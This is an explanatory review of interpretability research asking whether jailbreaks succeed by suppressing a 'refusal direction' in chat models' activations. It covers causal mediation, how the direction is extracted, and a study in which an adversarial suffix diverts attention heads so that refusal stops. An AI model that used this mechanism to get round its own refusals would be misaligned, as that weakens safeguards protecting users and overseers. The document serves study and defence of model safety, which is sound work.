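# Do jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal direction? Causal evidence and correlation

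## The claim and the ways it could be true

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama are large language models that developers have trained to follow instructions and to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, mention jailbreaks that use role-play, encoding, translation, text strings found by automated search, and conversations of several turns. Most experiments on jailbreaks compare a model's behaviour on the jailbreak with its behaviour on the plain prompt, which is the same request without the jailbreak.

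A simple explanation of jailbreaks, in circulation since 2024, is that they work by reducing activity along one direction in a model's internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published evidence from 13 open-source chat models that this direction governs whether a model refuses. They also tried one jailbreak on one small model and saw activity along the direction fall to roughly the level of harmless requests. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) went further in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, writing that attacks "share a universal mechanism" of wiping out activity along this direction. If this is right, many different jailbreaks work by lowering the same number, and a defender could monitor that number or stop it from falling. Yu and colleagues built a training method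 on this idea. If the number falls only as a side effect, a defence that keeps it from falling leaves the real cause in place.

### Directions and projections

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models, and each layer reads them and adds to them. This running vector is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward block processes each vector separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying neural networks, describes the residual stream as a passive communication channel between these components. After the last layer,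 the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the content of the stream at one layer and one token, so a statement about activations means little unless it specifies both.

Chat models wrap each message in a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's words end and the answer begins. The tokens between the request and the answer, called post-instruction tokens, are the last ones the model processes before it writes. As Kumar and Ahuja point out, these tokens are the same whatever the user typed, but their activations differ because attention heads have carried information into them from the message. That makes them a natural place to compare a plain prompt with a jailbroken one, which may be many times longer. The result can depend on which tokens are compared, however. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay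 in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that in successful role-play jailbreaks the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request tokens but weakened at the tokens where the answer begins.

Think of an activation with d numbers as a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, written r̂. Many researchers suppose that models encode concepts as directions of this sort, so that the further an activation reaches along r̂, the more strongly it expresses the concept. The refusal direction usually comes from a subtraction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones (the difference-in-means). The projection of an activation x onto it is

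r̂ᵀx = r̂₁x₁ + r̂₂x₂ + … + r̂_d x_d,

a single number for a given layer and token, which tells how far x extends along r̂. Whatever else the activation contains, at right angles to r̂, has no influence on this number.

Some papers report cosine similarity instead, which divides the projection by the length of the activation:

cos(r̂, x) = r̂ᵀx / ‖x‖.

A jailbreak can lower an activation's cosine similarity with r̂ without lowering its projection. Suppose an activation has length 10 and projection 6, so its cosine similarity is 0.6. If a jailbreak adds unrelated content that increases the length to 20 but leaves the component along r̂ unchanged, the projection stays at 6 and the cosine falls to 0.3. It is not obvious which measure matters more for the model's behavior, because most current models rescale the stream to a standard length before each component reads it, and in this example the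 projection after rescaling would also be halved. Arditi and colleagues plot the cosine in their analysis of a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues instead use a cosine to measure how closely the average shift in activations that an attack produces aligns with the reverse of the refusal direction. This measures the direction of the shift but not its size.

Changing the projection by hand is simple arithmetic. To give it the value m, a researcher adds the missing amount along r̂ while the model is running and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

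x′ = x + (m − r̂ᵀx) r̂.

Every causal test of the claim uses some relative of this operation.

### What the claim says

A model may refuse a harmful request on its own but answer it when a jailbreak is added. The claim is that, at a specified layer and specified tokens, the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction is lower with the jailbreak than without it, and that this difference is why the model complies.

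The first half of the claim, that jailbreaks lower activity along the refusal direction, can be measured, and it often holds but not always. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, tracks a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction under three types of attack. A persona prompt lowered the refusal projection but not the harmfulness projection, and a request recast as computer code lowered both. Prompts rewritten by another language model lowered the harmfulness projection but made the refusal direction more active, so the first half of the claim fails for them.

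The second half of the claim is causal, and measuring the projection alone cannot establish it. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which an effect depends causally on an event if it would have occurred given the event and would not have occurred without it. Applied to jailbreaks, "this is why" means that the model would have refused if the projection had stayed at its plain-prompt value and the jailbreak had otherwise been unchanged. Papers easily move from the measurement to a causal claim. *HARC* states in a heading that jailbreaks "succeed by suppressing prompt-side directions", but the passage beneath it reports where activations lie, which does not show that the suppression causes the success.

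The claim could cover every jailbreak, as Yu and colleagues come close to asserting, or only some. Kumar and Ahuja object to explanations that cover all inputs at once, because different attacks may strengthen or suppress different concepts and an attack that works for one category of harm may fail for another. The claim also depends on what "complies" means. Harmful compliance is a response that gives the harmful help the user asked for, but a model that stops refusing may instead ramble, answer a different question or give a harmless reply. A projection could therefore control whether a model refuses without controlling whether it gives that help. Chowdhury and colleagues score refusal, harmful compliance and everything else separately.

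### Three diagrams

A causal diagram is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Three simple diagrams fit the observation that the projection and refusal fall together. Each implies a different result if someone raises the projection directly while the jailbreak stays in place.

In the **mediator diagram**, arrows run from the jailbreak to the projection and from the projection to refusal. A mediator is a quantity through which a cause produces its effect, in this case the projection. The jailbreak changes something in the early processing of the prompt, which lowers the projection, and the low value causes later layers to process the prompt as they would a harmless request. If this diagram is right, raising the projection to its plain-prompt value should restore refusal even with the jailbreak present. If the jailbreak also suppresses refusal by another route, raising the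 projection should restore refusal only part of the time.

In the **common-cause diagram**, the jailbreak causes a change inside the model that separately lowers the projection and prevents refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe a possible change of this kind, although they do not present it as a rival to their own account. They picked out the eight attention heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction and found that the jailbreak drew those heads' attention away from the request and towards the added text. An attention head writes a whole vector, and the component along r̂ is only part of it. The same shift of attention could therefore deprive later layers of other information about the request, and that loss could end the refusal. If this diagram is right, raising the projection alone would leave the model compliant, but turning the attention back would restore both the projection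 and the refusal.

In the **readout diagram**, some other computation determines whether the model answers, and the projection then reflects the outcome. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of a behavioural effect unrelated to refusal, warns that a signal detected by a simple linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations, may have no causal connection to the output. Mueller and colleagues make the same criticism of a decade of probe research, arguing that the method returns many false positives because parts of a network often correlate with a concept without mediating it. If the readout diagram is right, raising the projection will not change the answer.

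The common-cause and readout diagrams both predict that raising the projection will not restore refusal, so that result cannot distinguish them, but other interventions might. If the projection is a readout, anything that restores refusal should also raise the projection. If an earlier change affects refusal and the projection separately, an experimenter could in principle reverse only its effect on refusal, and the model would then refuse while its projection stayed low.

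The projection has a separate value at every layer and token, so a real model may match different diagrams in different places. For example, the projection could be a cause at the post-instruction tokens in the middle layers and a readout in the last few layers. *HARC* reports a similar variation over the course of the answer. With the persona prompts and the rewritten prompts, activity along the refusal direction came back strongly once the model was writing its reply, but the model kept complying. *HARC* attributes this to the signal coming too late to redirect an answer already under way.

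The choice of layer also matters for the experiment. If someone raises the projection at only one layer, later layers still receive everything else the jailbreak changed and can lower the projection again. Failure to restore refusal by changing one layer is therefore weak evidence against mediation. The projection should be raised only to its plain-prompt value, because raising it far beyond that might make the model refuse almost anything, jailbroken or not. Kumar and Ahuja add that too large an increase takes activations outside the model's normal range and produces nonsense, which a careless scoring method could count as the end of harmful compliance.

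### Splitting the effect of a jailbreak

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through a given variable and the part that does not. It came out of statistics and epidemiology, where James Robins and Sander Greenland published an early version in 1992. *Direct and Indirect Effects*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013; first published in 2001), gave definitions that also hold for nonlinear systems. His running example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The problem is to work out how much of the recovery comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

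Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure how much of that change passed through a given component, they kept "nurse" and set the component to the value it had taken with "man". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising causal interpretability.

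The method is better suited to language models than to patients. A patient can't both receive a drug and go without it on the same occasion, and Pearl notes that measuring his natural effects would require testing the same people twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Such repeated testing is routine with a language model because, as Vig and colleagues observe, a researcher can produce the model's output for the same input under any intervention, including combinations that would never arise in use.

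Let Y(prompt, projection) be the probability that the model refuses a given prompt when the projection has a given value. Let M(plain) be the projection's value on the plain prompt and M(jailbreak) its value on the jailbroken one. Pairing each prompt with each value gives four possible runs, two of which happen without intervention.

| | Projection at M(plain) | Projection at M(jailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
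| **Plain prompt** | Y(plain, M(plain)): the ordinary refusal | Y(plain, M(jailbreak)): someone lowers the projection, with no jailbreak present |
| **Jailbroken prompt** | Y(jailbreak, M(plain)): someone raises the projection, with the jailbreak in place | Y(jailbreak, M(jailbreak)): the ordinary jailbreak |

The *total effect* of the jailbreak on refusal is the difference between the two runs that need no intervention:

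TE = Y(jailbreak, M(jailbreak)) − Y(plain, M(plain)).

It is negative when the jailbreak works. The *indirect effect* is the part that passes through the projection. Following Pearl, it is the change that comes from keeping the plain prompt and giving the projection the value it would have had under the jailbreak:

IE = Y(plain, M(jailbreak)) − Y(plain, M(plain)).

The *direct effect* is the part that takes any other route. The jailbreak is present, but the projection stays where the plain prompt would have put it:

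DE = Y(jailbreak, M(plain)) − Y(plain, M(plain)).

It would be convenient if TE were always DE + IE. Pearl shows that this holds in linear systems and that something less tidy holds in general. The exact relation uses the refusal that returns when someone raises the projection on the jailbroken prompt:

TE = DE − R, where R = Y(jailbreak, M(plain)) − Y(jailbreak, M(jailbreak)).

R is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from jailbreak back to plain. In a nonlinear system, R and IE can have very different sizes. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. With aspirin held at its untreated level, zero, the drug does nothing, so there is no direct effect. If aspirin without the drug also does nothing for this patient, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient.

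A jailbreak could behave like that drug. If it needs both a lower projection on the refusal direction and a second change, such as a stronger tendency to role-play, lowering the projection on a plain prompt has little effect (IE near zero), while raising it on the jailbroken prompt fully restores refusal (a large R). If either change is enough alone, lowering the projection on a plain prompt ends refusal, but raising it on the jailbroken prompt has no effect because the second change still prevents refusal. Two laboratories could therefore each run one of these experiments on the same model and correctly report opposite results.

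Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect for gender bias in GPT-2, and called this surprising in a nonlinear model. Effects on refusal are less likely to add up, since a model mostly either refuses or does not. Of the two quantities, R is the relevant one for the claim above, because the claim concerns what the model would have done *under the jailbreak* if the projection had not fallen. A restoration test measures R by raising the projection on a jailbroken prompt to its plain-prompt value. If the jailbreak works entirely through the projection, R equals the amount of refusal the jailbreak removed, and the direct effect is zero.

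### Controlling refusal and explaining jailbreaks

"This direction controls refusal" and "jailbreaks work through this direction" are different claims, though much of the discussion treats them as one. The evidence for the first comes mainly from two interventions. In a removal test, researchers set the component along the refusal direction to zero and see whether refusal stops. In an addition test, they add the direction and see whether refusal starts. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests across their models, removing the direction on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones, and concluded that it is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

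Neither test used a jailbreak, and neither covers the bottom row of the table, where R comes from. Removal shows how the model responds to a plain harmful prompt when the projection is low. This only approximates the top right cell, because removal sets the projection to zero and a jailbreak may not produce that value. Yu and colleagues instead set the projection to its average on harmless prompts, because that average may not be zero. Addition starts from a harmless request, which has no cell in the table.

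There is still a decent argument that jailbreaks work by lowering the projection onto the refusal direction. A low projection ends refusal on plain prompts, and some jailbreaks produce a low projection, so it seems unnecessary to look for another cause in those cases. This argument rules out the rival diagrams in which the projection has no effect on refusal. It leaves open the case in which a jailbreak lowers the projection and also does something else that would have ended refusal by itself. Similarly, if someone switches off a lamp during a power cut, turning the switch back on won't light it, even though the switch normally controls the lamp. Removal and addition tests on plain prompts show that the projection controls refusal there, but they don't show whether restoring it would bring back refusal under a jailbreak.

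*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a similar but more general distinction, using the claim that a model "has a refusal variable" as one of its examples. If adding a direction shifts the output, the direction is what the paper calls a control handle. Showing that the model itself computes with that direction as a variable takes further evidence, such as finding the same effect on other kinds of input. Jailbroken prompts are one such kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that such an intervention may affect several features at once or exploit pathways the model does not normally use, so it is evidence of causal influence but does not by itself explain the mechanism. This caution also applies to a successful restoration test, but less strongly, because restoration returns the projection to a value the model itself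 had produced for the same request.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) shows that a feature can affect refusal even when suppressing that feature does not explain why a jailbreak works. The paper studies sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts. Suppressing a safety feature made the model comply with a fraction of the prompts it had refused, so these features do affect refusal. On jailbroken prompts, restoring a feature rarely brought refusal back, and some features that were necessary for refusal were not the ones the attack suppressed. The paper attributes this to refusal being distributed across several features, none of which controls it alone. A difference-in-means direction may combine several of these narrower features, so the same experiment on the refusal direction could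 give a different result.

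## How the refusal direction is extracted and its layer and position chosen

Researchers can compute a refusal direction at any layer and post-instruction token, which often gives a hundred or more candidate directions in one model. When a jailbreak lowers the projection onto it, the meaning of that drop depends on the layer and token they chose and the prompts they averaged over. Most later work follows the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, often with different prompts or a different rule for choosing the layer.

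### From prompts to candidate vectors

The procedure starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. Arditi and colleagues sampled the harmful ones from three public collections of harmful requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions such as rewriting a sentence. They ran the model on every prompt and recorded the residual stream at the start of each layer, at each post-instruction token. For layer l and token i they then averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

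r(l, i) = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts).

This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. Llama-3 8B has 160 candidates, because it has 32 layers and its chat template puts five tokens after the request: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that label the next turn as the assistant's, and a line break.

Each candidate vector's length is the distance between the two averages. The addition test uses the vector at full length, so adding it moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one at the layer and token it came from. The removal test uses only the direction, r̂, and removes the component along it at every layer and every token. If a paper reports a refusal direction "at layer 12", the averages came from layer 12, but the removal test still acts on every layer.

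### Choosing one vector

To compare the candidates, the researchers needed a quick measure of refusal that did not require generating full answers. Chat models begin most refusals in a few stock ways, such as "I cannot" in Llama-3 or "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" in Qwen. Arditi and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities the model gave to those opening tokens and called the sum P. Their refusal score is the log-odds,

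log(P / (1 − P)),

which is zero when P is 50%, positive above that and negative below it.

They tested each candidate direction on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a benchmark that had not supplied the training prompts. They computed the average refusal score on the harmful prompts with the direction removed, and on the harmless prompts with it added. To measure side effects, they also removed the direction on the harmless prompts and computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the removal. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

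A candidate direction was eligible only if adding it gave an average refusal score above zero, removing it changed the model's output on harmless prompts by less than 0.1, and it came from the first four fifths of the layers. The chosen direction was the eligible candidate whose removal lowered refusal the most.

The selection excludes the last few layers because a vector from them might be little more than the direction for a token such as "I" or "As". The model scores each token in its vocabulary by how far the final activation extends along that token's direction, so removing such a vector would stop the model from writing that word. A score based only on the first word would then indicate that refusal had ended, even if the model handled the request as before.

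Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a direction very much like this while studying refusals that come from missing knowledge, not safety training, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. He took a direction from the end of the network and scored it against the vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the first word of the model's usual disclaimer about its knowledge. He then added a similar direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was slightly shorter than the activation itself, 97% of the answers opened like refusals, so a first-word score would have rated the direction almost perfect. But only 30% were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations also turned about a third of the answers into refusals.

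Excluding the last fifth of layers is a rule of thumb, since directions for opening words may not first appear at exactly that depth. Arditi and colleagues say their method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, and they describe the paper as an existence proof. The table gives their choices for six of the 13 models, with layers counted from zero.

| Model | Source layer | Source token | Refusal score on harmful prompts after removal | Refusal score on harmless prompts after addition | Change on harmless prompts |
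|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | last | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | last | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | second from the end | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | last | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | fifth from the end | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | fifth from the end | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

A score of −4.4 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1%, and a score of 1.6 to about 84%. Llama-3 70B only just qualified, with a score of 0.1, or about 53%. The chosen layers range from a quarter of the way through the network to more than three quarters. In nine of the 13 models, the vector came from the last token before the answer.

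Other researchers have made different choices, sometimes for the same model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the same layer and token as Arditi and colleagues to remove a direction from Llama-3 8B, but used layer 16 and the second token from the end to add one. For Qwen 7B, they chose layer 14, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose layer 17. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) skips the search and uses the last token at fixed fractions of the network's depth (0.36, 0.625 and 0.75), averaging over 450 prompts of each kind.

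*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) picks the layer with the largest gap in average projection between harmful prompts the model refused and harmless ones it answered. This gap measures how well the direction separates the two groups, not how much it affects the output. It also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change greatly with depth. In the multilingual model of *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal has a length of 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. "The refusal direction" therefore refers to a family of related vectors, and two papers that disagree about a jailbreak may have measured different ones.

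### What the subtraction mixes together

Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts in the data behind the refusal direction and answer nearly all the harmless ones. For the validation and test prompts, Arditi and colleagues made the match between harm and refusal complete by their own measure, dropping harmful prompts with a refusal score below zero and harmless prompts with a score above zero. The model's recognition of harm and its preparation to refuse are therefore both present in one set and absent from the other, so the subtraction cannot separate them and the resulting vector includes both. The researchers acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something hard to name.

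The vector also includes differences in subject and wording, because the harmful and harmless prompts are not paired. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with paired examples, subtraction cancels whatever each pair shares. Pairing a harmful request about chemistry with a harmless one about chemistry, for example, would cancel the topic. But a request about hacking in one set has no matching prompt in the other, which contains things like instructions to rewrite a sentence, so any average difference between the two sets stays in the vector.

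The validation step helps a little, because a vector that captured only the style of the training collections would be unlikely to end refusal on HarmBench prompts. But the selection accepts or rejects whole vectors, so a candidate that mixes refusal with subject matter can pass if its refusal part is strong enough to change the model's answers. Researchers then use the whole vector, including the subject matter part, to measure the projection under a jailbreak.

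An invented example with only two dimensions shows why the mixture matters. Let the first number in an activation be how strongly it represents recognised harm, and the second how strongly it represents refusal. Suppose refused harmful prompts average (4, 6) and harmless prompts average (0, 0). The difference-in-means is then (4, 6), which has length √(4² + 6²) = 7.21, so

r̂ = (4, 6) / 7.21 = (0.55, 0.83).

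The average refused prompt has a projection of 7.21. Now take two jailbreaks. The first leaves the activation at (4, 1), where the model still fully recognises the harm but the refusal component has nearly gone. The second leaves it at (1, 3), where most of the recognition has gone and half of the refusal component remains. Their projections are

(4 × 4 + 6 × 1) / 7.21 = 22 / 7.21 = 3.05,

(4 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 7.21 = 22 / 7.21 = 3.05.

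The first jailbreak acts on refusal directly, while the second acts mostly on the recognition of harm, so a defence against one might do little against the other. Both lower the projection from 7.21 to 3.05, so a researcher who recorded only the projection would miss this difference.

The same example shows a difficulty for restoration tests. To bring either projection back to 7.21, a researcher adds the same vector, 4.16r̂, or about (2.3, 3.5).

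| | Activation | Projection | Activation after raising the projection to 7.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | (4, 6) | 7.21 | (4, 6) |
| First jailbreak | (4, 1) | 3.05 | (6.3, 4.5) |
| Second jailbreak | (1, 3) | 3.05 | (3.3, 6.5) |

Neither activation returns to (4, 6). In the first case, the intervention raises recognised harm well above its plain-prompt value but leaves refusal below its plain-prompt value. If the model still complied, the refusal component might have been too low, and if it refused, the extra recognition of harm might have been the cause. The projection can therefore be raised to exactly its plain-prompt value, but it is less clear what the projection measures.

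The averages and validation scores include no jailbroken prompts, so a fall in the projection under a jailbreak can't result from choosing the vector to show one. But it also means the procedure picks the layer and token where the vector best controls refusal on plain prompts, and a jailbreak may have its main effect elsewhere. A role-play jailbreak, for instance, might strengthen the model's representation of a persona. If neither training set contains role-play, the subtraction is unlikely to capture that representation, and the projection could miss a change that strongly affects the outcome.

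### Sorting prompts by what the model did

Sorting prompts by the model's behaviour instead of by their content can reduce the mixing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) takes prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, averages activations over those the model refused, and subtracts the average over those it did not refuse. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) does something similar with 64 scenes, each written once as a statement and once as a question, and labels each version by whether the model refused it. If the model refuses one version of a scene and answers the other, the subtraction largely cancels their shared subject.

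In the invented example, suppose the model answers some harmful prompts whose average activation is (4, 1). Subtracting this from the refused average of (4, 6) gives (0, 5), which points only along refusal. The two jailbreaks now have different projections, 1 and 3. This works because the refused and answered prompts are equally harmful. If the model answers mainly the milder requests, their average might be (1, 1), and the difference would be (3, 5), which again includes recognised harm. Sorting prompts by whether the model refuses them helps only to the extent that the two groups match in other ways.

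Refused and answered prompts that do match can be hard to tell apart. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used difference-in-means to compute a refusal direction that was almost at right angles to its harm direction, with a cosine of 0.06. The refusal direction predicted the model's decision only weakly, with an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen answer) of 0.648, where guessing gives 0.5. The harm direction did about as well, at 0.640. A cleaner contrast may therefore produce a direction that is easier to interpret but worse at predicting what the model will do.

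Researchers can also compare harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) does this with matched pairs and takes the difference in activations at the request itself. The resulting harm direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the paper's refusal direction in one model, GPT-OSS. The choice of token probably contributes to the low similarity, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations cluster by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by whether the model refuses at the last token before the answer.

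The direction also depends on the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues built 11 directions from different categories of prompt, including hate speech, help with crime, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees). Most of the directions used the same harmless prompts for comparison, so the differences among those directions came from the refused prompts. The directions for safety categories were closer to one another than to the rest. With a cosine of 0.5, an activation that moves 2 units along one direction moves only 1 unit along the other, so a projection measured with the wrong category's direction can understate a change.

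### Why researchers subtract averages instead of training a classifier

An alternative to averaging is to train a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell the two sets of activations apart and use the direction it learns. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a classifier uses every training activation and can find a direction that separates the sets better than the line between their averages. Better separation helps predict refusal, but the resulting direction may be a poor one to intervene on.

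*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, explains why a classifier can learn the wrong direction. Suppose refusal moves an activation along (1, 0), the formality of a prompt moves it along (1, 1), and formality varies in the same way among refused and answered prompts. Answered prompts are then at (k, k) and refused ones at (2 + k, k), where k depends on formality. The average k is the same for both sets, so it cancels in the difference-in-means, which is (2, 0), the true direction for refusal. A classifier does better by subtracting the second number from the first, which removes the effect of formality and gives 2 for every refused prompt and 0 for every answered one. It therefore learns the direction (1, −1), which separates the sets perfectly but is 45 degrees away from the direction along which refusal moves the activation.

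Their experiments on truth directions support this. They added or subtracted each kind of direction and measured how far the model's judgements moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2 13B, with directions learned from statements about cities and their negations, logistic regression scored 0.33 for making false statements look true and 0.52 for making true ones look false. Difference-in-means scored 0.85 and 0.97, although the two methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70B model the advantage was smaller, and logistic regression scored slightly higher in one of the two cases. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduced the two 13B difference-in-means results with scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

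Nora Belrose gave a mathematical reason in 2023, in a blog post for the research group EleutherAI. Her argument allows for the possibility that the researcher's labels do not match the concept the model uses. The labels might say "harmful" while the model relies on something correlated with harm. Suppose the model reads its own concept as a linear score,

η(x) = βᵀx + α,

where β is unknown. The only assumption is that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. It follows that βᵀr must be positive, where r is the difference-in-means. If it were zero or negative, the score would be no higher on average for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and under the usual ways of measuring prediction error it could not beat a constant guess. Adding r therefore raises the model's own score whatever β happens to be. No other direction comes with this guarantee.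 In the invented example, adding pure refusal, (0, 1), would lower the score of a model with β = (3, −1), even though that β meets the assumption.

The proof applies to concepts that the model reads linearly, and it doesn't show whether the resulting change is large enough to alter an answer. A model that decides using recognised harm alone, β = (1, 0), and a model that decides using refusal alone, β = (0, 1), both respond as expected when a researcher adds (4, 6). The method works well for steering because it changes whichever of these concepts the model uses, so successful steering doesn't reveal which one that is. This makes it harder to tell how jailbreaks work.

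The removal test has the same ambiguity. EleutherAI's earlier work on erasing concepts showed that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linear information about a binary label. A later EleutherAI post extended the worst-case argument to erasure. At the layer and token where the averages were computed, removing the component along r̂ makes the harmful and harmless averages equal, so no linear classifier can use that activation to predict whether the prompt was harmful. The removal test may therefore end refusal by deleting information that the request is harmful, information that the model is about to refuse, or both.

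Difference-in-means cancels k in the formality example only because formality varies in the same way in both sets. If refused prompts were more formal on average, the difference would tilt towards (1, 1). Kazei found a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B, where the difference-in-means direction was 63 degrees from a trained classifier's direction. All the model's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, while many of its wrong answers concerned older events. The difference-in-means direction also captured this difference in topic and date, while the classifier's direction was more specific to the words that open a refusal. Difference-in-means remains a sensible default for interventions, but it depends on well-matched prompts, and the standard harmful and harmless collections are poorly matched.

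### Late layers and last tokens

A successful jailbreak ends with the model about to write something other than a refusal. The model produces the first word of its answer at the last post-instruction token, and Joad and colleagues call the activation there the model's "decision state". By the late layers, this activation contains much of what the model is about to write, so a direction that separates refusals from answers at that point will almost inevitably show a lower projection when a jailbreak succeeds. The lower projection may therefore be only a readout of the coming answer, since it would appear whether the jailbreak worked by hiding the harm, by changing the persona or in some other way.

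Selecting a direction by the effect of removing it rules out directions that reflect the decision to refuse but have no influence on the output. But the selected direction might carry a decision made in earlier layers, and removing it would stop refusal by preventing that decision from reaching the output. Such a direction is a mediator in the strict sense. At the last layer, everything the model writes depends on the final activation, so it is trivially true that a jailbreak works by changing that activation. Kazei makes a similar distinction about his own direction, writing that it shows where the commitment to refuse "is written, not the upstream circuitry computing it".

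This reading is less plausible for vectors taken from earlier layers and tokens. In Llama-3 8B, the chosen vector comes from layer 12 of 32, at the marker that ends the user's turn. Twenty layers and four more template tokens lie between that activation and the first word of the answer, so a low projection there could plausibly affect whether the model refuses. The Qwen 72B vector, by contrast, comes from the last token at layer 62, and the latest layer the selection rule allowed was 63.

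Qwen 1.8B is in between, with its vector taken from the last token when nine of its 24 layers remain. Arditi and colleagues also tested their one jailbreak on this model. The drop they saw along the refusal direction could have caused the model to comply, but they measured it at the last token, where the effects of an earlier decision would also be visible.

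## Measuring the projection under jailbreaks

The simplest way to study a jailbreak's internal effects is to run a model on a plain prompt, run it again with the jailbreak added, and compare the activations without altering them. This comparison can show whether the projection falls, at which layers and tokens, and whether it falls further when a jailbreak succeeds than when it fails. It can't show what the model would have done if the projection had not fallen, because the mediator, common-cause and readout diagrams all predict the fall. Differences in timing, or between types of jailbreak, can still make one diagram more plausible than another.

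### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues finished their experiments by studying an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly meaningless text that a search algorithm finds and an attacker appends to a request. They tested one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused, from HarmBench and a similar collection called JailbreakBench, and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes served as a control, because adding any nonsense text might disturb the activations. For comparison, they also ran 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca that the model did not refuse.

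The cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction, measured at the last token before the answer, was very high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high with a random suffix. It dropped sharply with the adversarial suffix, to about the level of the harmless instructions.

To find the source of the drop, they projected the output of each attention head and feed-forward block onto r̂ and picked out the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, the output of these heads along the refusal direction was far smaller than with a random suffix or none. From the last token, these heads normally attend mainly to the request, but under the adversarial suffix they attended mainly to the suffix. A random suffix shifted their attention less.

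These measurements suggest a chain of events in which the suffix captures the heads' attention, the heads pass on less about the request, activity along the refusal direction falls, and the model answers. Arditi and colleagues measured every step except the last. They ran no restoration test, so the evidence for that step comes from their removal tests on plain prompts. They say their analysis covers only one model and one example and is not a comprehensive account of how suffixes work.

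Some of the measured drop could be an artefact. The suffix may lower the cosine partly by increasing the activation's norm, and a random suffix with the same number of tokens doesn't necessarily produce an activation with the same norm. It may also be less clear what the direction represents on prompts much longer or stranger than those used to find it. Neither problem seems likely to explain a drop all the way to the level measured on harmless prompts, but both matter more when the reported differences are small.

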